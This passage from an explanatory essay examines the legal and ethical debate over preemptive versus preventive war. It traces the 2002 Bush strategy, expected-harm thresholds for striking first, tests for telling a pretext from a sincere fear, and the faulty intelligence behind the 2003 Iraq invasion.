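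The International Court of Justice has left open whether a state may strike before an attack begins, but in other cases it has tested claims of necessity by comparing what a government said with what it did. In 1986 it considered American action against Nicaragua, which the United States had defended as protection for El Salvador. The judges observed that the measures began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the main rebel offensive. In 2003, when they considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, they found no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, though it had complained repeatedly about mines. The US Navy had also described one platform as a "target of opportunity". Such details can expose a pretext, but judges can find them only when there is a record of the danger to compare with the response.

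### What the Bush administration changed

In *Graduation Speech at West Point*, Bush (2002) told new army officers on June 1 to be ready for "pre-emptive action when necessary". Earlier in the speech, he said the country must "confront the worst threats before they emerge". A threat that hasn't emerged can't be about to strike, so Bush was describing prevention but calling it "pre-emptive", the more respectable word.

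The National Security Strategy turned the speech into policy that September. Its fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, deals with weapons of mass destruction. The adjective "preventive" doesn't appear in it. The argument for striking first has three steps:

1. International law has long let states defend themselves against an imminent attack, and lawyers usually looked for a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces.
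2. Terrorists and hostile states now seek weapons that they can hide, deliver covertly and use without warning, so the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat".
3. "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and the stronger the case for acting first, even when the time and place of the attack are uncertain.

The second step changes what counts as evidence, and it is reasonable. Troop movements mattered only as a sign that an attack was coming. If an attacker with a hidden weapon would give no such sign, a government could accept other evidence, such as an intercepted order, and still require that the attack be imminent.

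In the third step, the administration made the legal test stakes-sensitive by tying the case for action to the size of the threat. In the last section's example, the threshold for war was 5 percent, and it falls to one percent if the feared harm grows fivefold. Under Webster's test, the same increase makes no difference, because the state still has to show that an attack is imminent.

A defender could answer that "threat" here means the overall danger, including its likelihood, which would make the sentence close to a truism. But the size of the harm was clearly meant to count, since the chapter also gives "the magnitude of potential harm" as one of three reasons why the United States can no longer wait to react.

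This is still a milder position than the one-percent doctrine. The chapter names no probability and does not direct officials to treat a small chance as a certainty. In it, the government also promises to weigh the consequences of its actions, which makes the harm from acting relevant again. Condoleezza Rice went further in a speech on October 1, 2002, saying that "the risks of waiting must far outweigh the risks of action". If "far outweigh" means five to one, the threshold for the war in the example rises from 5 percent to 25 percent, though it would still fall as the feared harm grew.

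The administration acknowledged the danger of abuse, writing that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat, "nor should nations use preemption as a pretext for aggression". The chapter ends by assuring readers that America's reasons will be clear, its force measured and its cause just. It doesn't explain how to tell a pretext from a sincere fear, and it gives no outside body the job of deciding. The warning about pretexts is addressed to nations in general, and readers have to rely on the administration's assurance about the United States' own conduct.

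Wilmshurst identifies a deeper problem, which she calls a "fatal flaw": nobody can judge afterwards whether a preventive attack was lawful, because the threat had not yet materialized. After a preemptive strike, investigators can look for evidence that an attack was imminent, such as orders or loaded aircraft. If they find no sign of a threat after a preventive strike, the attacker can say that it acted before one developed.

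Not everyone agreed that the strategy broke with the law. Project On Government Oversight's *Preemptive War and International Law* suggests that the strategy, on its face, keeps the existing rule and concerns how it applies to new situations. The paper adds that one could argue the rule never required an attack to be imminent, only that a state act before it is too late to prevent catastrophe. This describes the second step fairly, but it doesn't fit the third step or a promise to confront threats before they emerge.

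The administration published a new strategy in March 2006, three years after invading Iraq, where it had failed to find the expected weapons. It wrote that the place of preemption "remains the same". The new text kept the passage about uncertainty over the time and place of an attack, and the assurance that the reasons for acting would be clear, the force measured and the cause just. It also stressed a strong preference for dealing with weapons programs through diplomacy. That May, Bush returned to West Point and again promised to confront threats "before they fully materialize" (The Washington Times, 2006).

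### Yoo's proposal

The American law professor John Yoo, who worked at the Justice Department from 2001 to 2003, offered the fullest legal argument for the change. While he was there, a department opinion on Iraq addressed when the United States could use force in anticipatory self-defense. In *Using Force*, Yoo (2004) then made a general case for a different rule.

Yoo's argument starts from the purpose of the imminence requirement. A state may not attack a neighbor merely because the neighbor might attack one day, since most such attacks never come. An attack that is hours away is far more likely to happen, so imminence works as a rough measure of probability. But it leaves out how bad the attack would be, so a rule based on time alone treats a raid on a border post and a nuclear strike on a city the same way. Yoo would have governments multiply the probability of an attack by the harm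 it would do, and compare the result with the harms of using force. He would also have them consider whether they are about to lose the chance to act.

This is the calculation from the last section, p × H > C, proposed as a legal rule. It has advantages over imminence for an honest, well-informed government. Such a government wouldn't go to war over a small attack certain to come tomorrow if the war would do more harm than the attack. It also wouldn't have to wait until a nuclear missile was on the launch pad.

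An article from the Hoover Institution makes a similar proposal with more conditions. It replaces imminence with "necessity", which depends on the size and likelihood of the threat, whether the government has exhausted the alternatives, and whether the attack fits the purposes of the UN Charter. The condition about alternatives makes war much harder to justify when a modest measure would remove most of the threat. Requiring imminence has a similar effect, because a state that still has time for inspections or talks can't claim that an attack is about to happen.

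The weakness of these proposals is that the attacking government supplies the numbers. Suppose analysts agree only that the chance of a threat lies somewhere between half a percent and 10 percent, and that the harm would be between 5,000 and 50,000 units. The expected harm is then anywhere from 25 to 5,000 units. A war that causes 500 units of harm is indefensible at the low estimate and easily justified at the high one, and an official could argue for either conclusion without lying. The Hoover article's test also depended heavily on its inputs when applied to the invasion of Iraq, where the article began by stating that Saddam Hussein's government had possessed chemical and biological weapons.

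### Deterrence and imitation

Walzer had answered an older version of Yoo's argument in 1977. For centuries European statesmen had defended preventive wars by arguing that it was better to fight a growing rival now than to fight later on worse terms. Walzer replied that if every government reasoned this way, wars would follow whenever power shifted. Growing strength is not the same as an intent to attack, and a state that goes to war over strength alone is killing people who may never have meant it any harm.

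But in a 2002 article about Iraq in *The New Republic*, he acknowledged that modern weapons might have narrowed the gap between preemption and prevention. If a missile leaves no time to respond, the last safe moment to act may come well before any visible preparation for an attack.

Bush's defenders built on this point. At West Point, Bush said that the threat of retaliation means nothing to terrorist networks "with no nation or citizens to defend", and that containment fails when dictators can secretly give weapons to terrorists. A government can tolerate a hostile state's arsenal if deterrence works, as the United States tolerated the Soviet one. But if deterrence doesn't work and there will be no visible mobilization, a government that waits until an attack is imminent may not act before the bomb goes off.

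In December 2002, Steinberg, O’Hanlon and Susan Rice (no relation to Condoleezza Rice) of the Brookings Institution accepted part of this argument in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (2002). They thought that striking known terrorist groups early was fairly uncontroversial, because what these groups had done and said was an adequate substitute for evidence of an imminent attack. They disagreed with the strategy about states, because dictators tend to value their power and their lives, which another government can threaten. North Korea had possibly owned a bomb or two since the early 1990s and had not started a war. Saddam Hussein had not attacked an American ally in the region since 1991, once the United States had made its commitments clear.

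They also quoted Condoleezza Rice from 2000, before she joined the administration. She had written that if such regimes did get weapons of mass destruction, the weapons would be "unusable" because using them would bring "national obliteration".

The administration helped its critics by conceding in the strategy that none of the new threats could rival the destructive power of the Soviet Union. If the size of the feared harm were decisive, the case for preventive war would have been stronger in the late 1940s, before the Soviet arsenal grew. President Truman's government considered such a war and rejected it. The 2002 argument therefore depends on the claim that rogue leaders are more likely to attack than Soviet leaders were. Al-Qaeda had already shown that it would attack. The evidence for Iraq or North Korea was much weaker, and the administration mostly asserted that their leaders were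 more willing to gamble.

Steinberg and colleagues also worried that advertising a readiness to strike weapons sites would encourage enemies to hide them, making a strike less likely to work. An enemy that expects an invasion to overthrow it may also use the weapons the invasion was supposed to remove. They complained that the strategy didn't distinguish between destroying weapons and overthrowing regimes, though the consequences are very different.

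Their most lasting concern was that other states would borrow the doctrine. India had nearly gone to war with Pakistan earlier in 2002, and its finance minister, Jaswant Singh, had welcomed the new American emphasis. Russia was threatening Georgia over Chechen fighters. They wrote that governments already close to fighting could use the doctrine as a pretext for "an action they already wished to take", though no country would start a war just because Washington had supplied an argument.

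Vladimir Putin made a similar argument in May 2022, when he described the invasion of Ukraine as a preemptive response to coming aggression. The American doctrine made it harder for Washington to object to this kind of argument. It would go too far to say that the doctrine caused the invasion, and governments were inventing threats long before 2002.

The Brookings scholars wanted to keep preventive force as an option. *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* (Steinberg, 2005) concluded that it was rare but had a legitimate role against some of the most dangerous threats. In 2002 Steinberg had objected to making it a formal doctrine instead of reserving it for exceptional cases.

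### Imminence since 2012

Lawyers who rejected the Bush strategy were also loosening the requirement of imminence. Wilmshurst held in 2005 that preventive force had no basis in law, but that imminence couldn't be only a matter of time. In her view, a government could also consider the gravity of the threatened attack, including whether it would be a catastrophic use of weapons of mass destruction. The government had to act in good faith and on sound evidence, and only when any further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself.

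Daniel Bethlehem, who took part in her study and later became the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published sixteen principles in 2012 on self-defense against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. They list five factors for judging whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks
- its likely scale
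- whether there will be another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders

A government doesn't need to know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that the attack is imminent.

Both of Yoo's numbers, probability and scale, are on this list. In 2016 Brian Egan, the Obama administration's State Department legal adviser, adopted much the same list of factors, and Britain's attorney general followed in 2017. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts the argument that Egan's speech started. Jack Goldsmith, who had been a senior Justice Department lawyer under Bush, called Egan's position virtually equivalent to Bush's, but Bethlehem insisted there was a big difference.

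Both had a point. Bethlehem's factors do let the size of the harm make up for weaker evidence about timing, but he was writing about groups that had usually attacked already and had promised to do so again, so the prior probability of another attack was high. Akande and Liefländer (2017) commented on his principles in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense* and found that the exact content of all three requirements remained somewhat unclear.

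Recent debate has centered on the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Middle East Eye reported that the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three readings of when a state may use force in self-defense. On the strictest, it may respond only after an attack. On the middle reading, it may also act to stop an imminent attack. "Imminent" can mean either that the attack is about to happen, or that an enemy has the intent and means to attack and the state won't have another chance to stop it. On the loosest reading, a state may strike preventively, which Milanovic considers unlawful.

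The "last chance" version of imminence can permit an attack years before there is a bomb, because the last chance to stop a nuclear program by bombing may come when engineers move it into a mountain. If a government also infers the intent to attack from years of hostile speeches, imminence no longer separates preemption from prevention.

The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran as a lawful response to an imminent attack. But a group of UN human rights experts, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack on Israel or the United States.

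The American case in 2026 was harder to defend. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the threat was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, which would then retaliate against American bases. President Trump contradicted him within hours. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* replied to Rubio that a state can't claim to preempt retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out.

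The State Department's legal adviser dropped the argument in April, in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The adviser claimed instead that an armed conflict with Iran had been under way since at least June 2025, so the United States didn't need to show imminence again. But the adviser also argued that any judgment about imminence should account for "the immense destructive power of nuclear weapons", and cited Bethlehem, whose principles concerned armed groups rather than states. In a footnote, the adviser added that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack by a rogue regime would come before the regime had a weapon.

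Chatham House found no available legal justification for the 2026 attack on Iran, and holds that a state may strike first only when the enemy has readied its forces and decided to attack. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the operation was illegal, but also reports that many governments reacted mildly or even supportively. The governments' reaction could matter more in the long run, since unwritten international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful. Chatham House reports that at the Security Council's emergency session, Colombia was the only member apart from Russia and China to center its statement on the ban on force.

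## How a low threshold can serve as a pretext

An accuser that supplies its own estimates, as it does under Yoo's rule and the 2002 strategy, can pick estimates that permit a war it already wants, and it has to exaggerate less when the threshold is lower.

### Pretext, error and exaggeration

A stated reason is a pretext if it isn't the actor's real reason. Goodman (2006) notes in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* that Hitler built support at home for his first conquests by claiming that foreign governments were denying Germans self-determination. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let him take the German-speaking border districts of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 he occupied the remaining Czech lands, where few Germans lived.

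Finding weapons after a war, or failing to find them, doesn't settle whether the accuser was sincere. If a state is attacked for its oil, the accusation that it had weapons is a pretext even though it may turn out to be true. Officials who attack because they wrongly believe a state has a weapons program have made an error, but they haven't used a pretext.

A better question is whether the accuser would have attacked even if it had believed there was no threat. But this question can also mislead, because a government with two reasons for war, either of them enough, would have attacked without the fear even though the fear was real. Within the same government, one minister may fear a bomb while another wants military bases. People who want a war can also talk themselves into believing in the threat.

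The essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Many scholars have complained that this definition is imperfect, and it is hard to apply to a secret program because the people who know most about such a program are seldom disinterested.

A speaker can inflate a threat without lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of warning a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may be true, but the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Under the one-percent doctrine, officials can leave out almost as much, because once they have argued for a one percent chance, they don't need to say anything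 more about probability.

Officials can exaggerate a threat they really fear, perhaps to win over a hesitant parliament. They can also describe a threat accurately and still use it as a pretext.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs of inflation:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with each other
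- a double standard that favors alarming intelligence
- circular reasoning, as when officials cite a ruler's hostility as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of hostility

A run of worst-case claims is suspicious because unrelated questions are unlikely to all have alarming answers. If five unrelated questions about a suspect are each equally likely to have a reassuring or an alarming answer, the chance that all five answers are alarming is 1 in 32.

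The Cato chapter attributes national errors about threats mainly to deliberate misleading rather than misperception. It suggests that analysts like to blame misperception partly because the remedies, such as better intelligence, don't threaten powerful interests. This account may be true of American politics in general, but it can't establish what motivated a particular official. The chapter also allows that leaders who grow up hearing exaggerated warnings may come to believe them sincerely.

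### Mixed motives

Governments often have several reasons for what they do, and two international courts have dealt with this in opposite ways.

In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered Nicaragua's claim that the United States was using the defense of El Salvador as a pretext to force Nicaragua to comply with American demands. The court replied that an additional motive, even a more decisive one, would not remove the right of self-defense if El Salvador had suffered an armed attack and the other conditions were met. It called only for "special caution" in examining the American allegations.

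Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for purposes the Convention doesn't allow. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the Convention*, a government can violate Article 18 even when the restriction breaches no other article. If the government had both a proper and an improper purpose, the judges decide which was predominant. According to Strasbourg Observers (2017), they weigh all the circumstances as these change over time, so a measure that began honestly can become abusive. The judges have also moved away from presuming that a government acted in good faith and then looking for proof that it didn't. Even so, *When is a State’s ‘Hidden Agenda’ Proven?* describes the problems of evidence in these cases as complex.

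The International Court of Justice can set motive aside because it requires an armed attack, and many accusations fail that requirement. Under a low threshold, far fewer accusations fail on the facts. Motive then matters much more, because an opportunist can meet the factual test more easily.

### Why the accused can't clear itself

A standard of proof restrains an accuser only if some accusations fail to meet it. Whether any fail depends on what the accused can do to make the accusation less probable, and the most obvious step is to let inspectors in.

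Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a suspected state is hiding a weapons program. Inspectors find the program in 90 percent of violators and correctly clear 90 percent of innocent states. Out of 1,000 such suspects, 100 are violators and 900 are innocent. After one inspection, 10 violators and 810 innocent states have passed, so a state that passes has a 10 in 820, or 1.2 percent, chance of being a violator.

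Under the one-percent doctrine, a state that passes the inspection is still a target. States that fail are targets too, so the result can't change the decision. A second clean inspection would change it, because only one violator and 729 innocent states would pass both times. The chance that a state with two clean inspections is a violator would be 0.14 percent, which is below the one-percent threshold.

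An accuser that still wants to attack can say that the prior was too low, perhaps because the ruler has lied before or has used such weapons. If the prior was 50 percent, two clean inspections lower the chance only to 1.2 percent. That is still above the one-percent threshold, so the accused is a target again.

| Clean inspections | Chance of a program, prior of 10% | Chance of a program, prior of 50% |
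|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| One | 1.2% | 10% |
| Two | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| Three | 0.015% | 0.14% |

Honest analysts could disagree about whether the prior should be 10 percent or 50 percent, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the higher figure was chosen for convenience.

The accuser can also find fault with the inspectors. If they catch only half of all violators, one clean inspection still leaves a 5.8 percent chance of a violation with the lower prior. The table also assumes that inspections are independent. If inspectors would miss the same hiding place twice, a second clean result gives no further reassurance. This is a serious objection that a sincere accuser would raise too.

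More inspections can hurt an innocent state. If each one has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, ten inspections have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. An accuser that counts every failure and explains away every pass will probably get its evidence eventually.

A stakes-sensitive threshold gives the accuser an easier method, which is to claim a larger harm. The earlier war cost 500 units to avert a harm of 10,000, so its threshold was 5 percent. With a prior of 10 percent, one clean inspection is enough to clear the accused. But if the accuser claims that the catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent, and even the 0.14 percent probability that remains after two clean inspections exceeds it.

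Each clean inspection divides the odds of a hidden program by nine. The accuser can cancel that reduction by describing a catastrophe about nine times as bad, which takes much less effort than an inspection. It might claim that several cities would be destroyed instead of one, add an economic collapse, or count the harm to future generations. Inspectors can't refute these claims, because searching a factory doesn't show how much harm a weapon would do.

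Assessing the dangers of war honestly would limit this tactic, because the earlier 2 percent risk of the war backfiring keeps the threshold above 2 percent. With the lower prior, one clean inspection would then clear the accused again. But the accuser also estimates this risk, and can say that the war will go well.

Lawyers have argued for centuries about whether to deny rulers a right because they will abuse it. In his notes, Goodman traces this debate to Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who in 1625 defended wars to protect another ruler's subjects. Grotius knew that greedy rulers would use this as an excuse, but thought that a right doesn't disappear because evil men abuse it. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected that Grotius had given ambitious rulers "numberless pretexts".

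Goodman argues that legalizing humanitarian wars is at least as likely to discourage wars with ulterior motives as to encourage them. This could happen because a government that has told its public it is fighting to stop a massacre will find it harder to continue once the massacre stops. The argument applies poorly to the one-percent doctrine. A state can visibly stop a massacre, but it can't easily show that the chance it has a hidden weapon is below one percent, so the accuser's stated reason for fighting may never go away.

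### What onlookers can learn from an attack

Two accusers might suspect the same country when, after one clean inspection, there is still a 1.2 percent chance that it has a weapons program. One sincerely fears the program, and the other wants the country's oil. The one-percent doctrine would allow both to attack and give the same explanation. An onlooker who had thought that half of all accusers were opportunists would have no reason to change that estimate.

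With a threshold of 5 percent, a sincere accuser would accept the clean result and stop, while the opportunist would have to give up its war or break the rule openly. A higher threshold can therefore expose bad faith, but 10 of the 100 violators among the 1,000 suspects would pass the inspection and escape attack.

The opportunist could instead claim to have secret evidence. The Cato chapter explains that few organizations can afford the surveillance needed to learn about foreign missiles, so most information about such threats comes from the government or from analysts close to it. Similarly, when the United States declined to reveal its evidence about arms smuggling through Nicaragua, saying that disclosure would endanger its sources, the International Court of Justice said it had no way to assess that evidence.

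### Mistaken attacks in good faith

An accuser who attacks an innocent state may have acted in good faith. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) presents a formal model of preventive war in which a state can invest in new military power and its rival can attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the two stay at peace, because the threat of war deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to confront its rival with finished weapons. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

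A simplified version with the numbers used above shows how many of these attacks can be mistaken. If the rival never attacks without evidence, a state that wants the weapons badly enough will start a secret program and hope to escape detection. But if the state always did so, the rival would always attack, and the state would have no reason to pay for a program bound to end in war. Neither pattern is stable, so the state arms some of the time and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence.

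The rival will mix attacking and waiting in this way only if the two seem equally good, which happens when the chance of a hidden program is exactly at the rival's threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, 19 out of 20 attacks made without evidence will hit a state that has no program. At 0.05 percent, 1,999 out of 2,000 will. Nobody in this example lies or miscalculates. These figures don't measure how often attacks happen, and real governments don't calculate this neatly, but a government could be completely sincere and still have a long record of mistaken attacks.

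*Hedging for Better Bets* presents a more hopeful model, in which the uncertainty is about whether the two states' interests conflict at all. If a declining state responds to a rising one with limited containment, short of war, a hostile rival has less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Friendly behavior is then stronger evidence of good intentions, strong enough to avert a preventive war even when a large shift in power is coming. A sincere accuser therefore has a reason to try measures short of war even if they don't remove the danger, because the other side's reaction helps show its intentions.

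### Four tests for pretext

Since neither the accuser's words nor an empty weapons site can establish bad faith, outsiders have to look at how the accuser behaved. Four questions are useful:

1. Did the accuser choose its response before it had the evidence?
2. Did contrary evidence change its plan?
3. Did it treat equal threats alike?
4. Did it try cheaper responses?

An early war plan is weak evidence that a stated threat is a pretext, because armed forces plan for many wars that their governments don't intend to fight. An early decision to attack is stronger evidence, especially if officials discussed how to justify it before asking whether the threat existed. Nafziger (2014) argues in *Going to War* that long-running disputes often lead governments to decide on force and then declare an artificial cause. Still, a government may have decided early because it already had good evidence from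 an earlier crisis.

The Nicaragua judgment illustrates the test about contrary evidence, although it concerned an attack said to be under way rather than a future danger. The American accusation was partly true, since the judges found that arms had passed through Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador until early 1981. After the United States complained, Nicaragua seems to have promptly closed an airstrip that smugglers had probably used. From then on, the evidence of arms traffic was very weak, even though the United States was watching the region closely. American military measures came later. A sincere accuser might still have suspected hidden smuggling, but it would have had to explain why the danger now called for a stronger response.

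If weapons inspectors find nothing, the clearest warning sign of a pretext would be that the accuser then raises its estimate of the harm. A clean inspection is a reason to lower the estimated chance that a program exists, but it gives no reason to think the program's weapons would kill more people. An accuser can guard against this suspicion by saying in advance which findings would persuade it not to attack.

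Unequal treatment was also an issue in the Nicaragua case. Some of the arms reportedly reached El Salvador through Honduras, which nobody suspected of wanting to help the rebels. The judges would not presume that Nicaragua was responsible for traffic on its territory while presuming the opposite about its neighbors. But unequal treatment can have an innocent explanation. Attacking one of two equally dangerous suspects may do more harm than attacking the other. If it would do ten times as much harm, the probability needed to justify it is ten times as high. A government that attacks only the weaker suspect may therefore be applying its threshold honestly.

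The judges reasoned that if the United States had evidence of the smuggling, it could have taken the less drastic step of using that evidence to intercept the arms, perhaps by placing a strong patrol force along Nicaragua's borders with El Salvador and Honduras. They found it hard to believe that the United States would instead have continued its military activities against Nicaragua if its only purpose had been self-defense. The United States had also refused to give the Nicaraguans the details they said they needed to stop the smuggling. Protecting its sources may have been a good reason to refuse, but it wouldn't explain why the United States didn't intercept the arms.

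An opportunist that knows about this test can pretend to try a measure short of war. It can issue an ultimatum that the accused is unable to meet, or let inspectors in and then attack before they finish. So it matters whether the accuser gave the measure time to work and would have called off the attack if it had succeeded. In the earlier example, adding an alternative that cost 20 units raised the threshold for war from 5 percent to 24 percent. An accuser set on war therefore has a strong reason to insist, before anyone has tried such measures, that they are useless.

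## Whether the case for invading Iraq was pretext or error

In March 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. The Bush administration had argued that he was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a nuclear weapons program. Search teams later found no significant stockpiles and no nuclear program, so the main stated reason for the war was false. Whether it was also a pretext depends on why American officials chose to invade.

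### What the agencies believed

American analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, because it had fooled them before. In November 1990, the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, according to the *Case Study* of the WMD Commission, a panel that Bush appointed in 2004 under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. Iraq also didn't admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. The commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion harden until they required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, but not for starting with a high suspicion.

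UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Two years later, US intelligence agencies saw no sign of major steps to restart the nuclear program. Most of them had changed their minds by October 2002, when they issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They thought it probably couldn't make one before 2007 if it had to enrich its own uranium.

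Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) did not think the evidence added up to "a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear program. The Energy Department rejected the main piece of evidence but accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the program. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

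The agencies thought that Iraq was holding off on terrorist attacks against the United States for now, because getting caught would give Washington a stronger reason for war. They also judged, with low confidence, that Saddam might help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack if he became desperate enough. If they were right, an invasion would make such an attack more likely.

In May 2002 the White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, although the intelligence agencies hadn't first prepared a classified assessment. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate Intelligence Committee report, recounts that senators requested the estimate in September, when Congress was already debating military action. The agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to these weapons, and they had about three weeks to write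 one.

The CIA's public version of the classified estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was worded more confidently. It dropped "We judge that" from the opening statement that "Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, and it left out the note directing readers to INR's dissent on the nuclear question.

### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear case depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which American intelligence learned about in March 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about an 81-millimeter rocket made from the same alloy, with exactly the same dimensions.

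The WMD Commission describes how the CIA and its allies continued to defend the centrifuge theory. The Army's conventional weapons experts said the tubes would make poor rockets, but their two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also thought $17.50 was a suspiciously high price for a rocket tube, until an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for one with looser specifications.

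When Iraq said that the aluminum tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. This is a mistake in probability. If an admission would have made a nuclear purpose more likely, a denial has to make it at least slightly less likely. If both answers raised the probability, analysts would know before asking that their estimate would rise, so they should already have raised it.

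### Niger and Curveball

The claim that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger came from a foreign intelligence service, which reported a deal for 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. INR called claims of this kind "highly dubious". Even if true, they would have been weaker evidence than they seemed, because Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium in storage, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected every year.

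Cheney asked the CIA for more information about the deal, and in February 2002 it sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract but recalled a 1999 Iraqi delegation that he thought had wanted to discuss uranium. In October the CIA persuaded the White House to remove the claim from a presidential speech. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, later acknowledged that two CIA memos had warned him about the evidence, as the interviewer notes in the White House's *Dr. Condoleezza Rice Interviewed by Jim Lehrer* (2003). Bush still made the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government, and this time nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove it.

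The documents behind the story were crude forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. American officials had had copies since October, but the CIA didn't examine them properly for months. The IAEA recognized the forgery immediately.

The main source on biological weapons was an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had told a foreign service about mobile laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him, though the foreign service wouldn't let Americans question him directly. He had made the story up, and in 2004, travel records showed that he hadn't been in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons site.

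### The argument for war

On September 8, 2002, Rice told CNN's *Late Edition* that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". That was false, and The New York Sun's *Rice Says She Knew of Doubts Over Key Iraqi Nuclear Intelligence* reports that she later admitted she had known of the disagreement.

In the same interview, Rice said that "the burden of proof is on him", meaning Saddam. She had a legal argument for this, because Iraq had agreed to disarm under UN supervision after losing the Gulf War. However, Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not produce complete records. Its failure to account for them breached its obligations but was only weak evidence that they still existed.

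Rice also used the size of the feared harm to make up for missing evidence. When the interviewer asked how close Iraq was to a bomb, she said there would always be some uncertainty but spoke mostly about the harm, saying that nobody wanted "the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". She contrasted acting soon with waiting for "100 percent surety", without considering any level of certainty in between.

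A month later Bush (2002), in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, repeated the image and said Americans had "every reason to assume the worst". He warned Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it made, bought or stole enough enriched uranium. He didn't mention the agencies' view that Iraq probably couldn't make its own before 2007. He also said Iraq could give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists "on any given day", though the agencies thought this likely only if Saddam was desperate.

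Bush said less about the risks of acting. He admitted that war could be difficult and that a doomed regime might try "cruel and desperate measures". But he answered fears that removing Saddam would make things worse by saying that the situation "could hardly get worse".

In August 2002 Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The administration was not publicly arguing that a one percent chance was enough to justify war. Officials may have been certain, or they may have doubted that the public would support a war over a small chance.

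No document made public so far shows anyone applying the one-percent doctrine to the decision to invade. Suskind claimed the doctrine lay behind the planning, but when The American Prospect asked him about it, he didn't cite any decision about Iraq. Tenet wrote in his memoir that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about whether the Iraqi threat was imminent. A lack of debate would fit the doctrine, but it would also fit a government that was already sure about the weapons, or one that wanted the war regardless.

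Bush came closest to the one-percent doctrine after the invasion. In December 2003 the television journalist Diane Sawyer asked him about the difference between stating as fact that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and saying that it might acquire them. Bush replied, "So what's the difference?"

### Powell and the inspectors

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American evidence to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, and promised that it came from "solid sources", according to ReliefWeb's *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm*. Those sources included Curveball and a second informant, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator almost a year earlier. According to the WMD Commission, Powell was trying to remove questionable material from the speech, and intelligence officials never passed on the serious doubts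 about Curveball. But he was careless about the nuclear claim based on aluminum tubes, which Warrick (2003) had publicly challenged twelve days earlier in the Washington Post article *US Claim on Iraqi Nuclear Program Is Called Into Question*.

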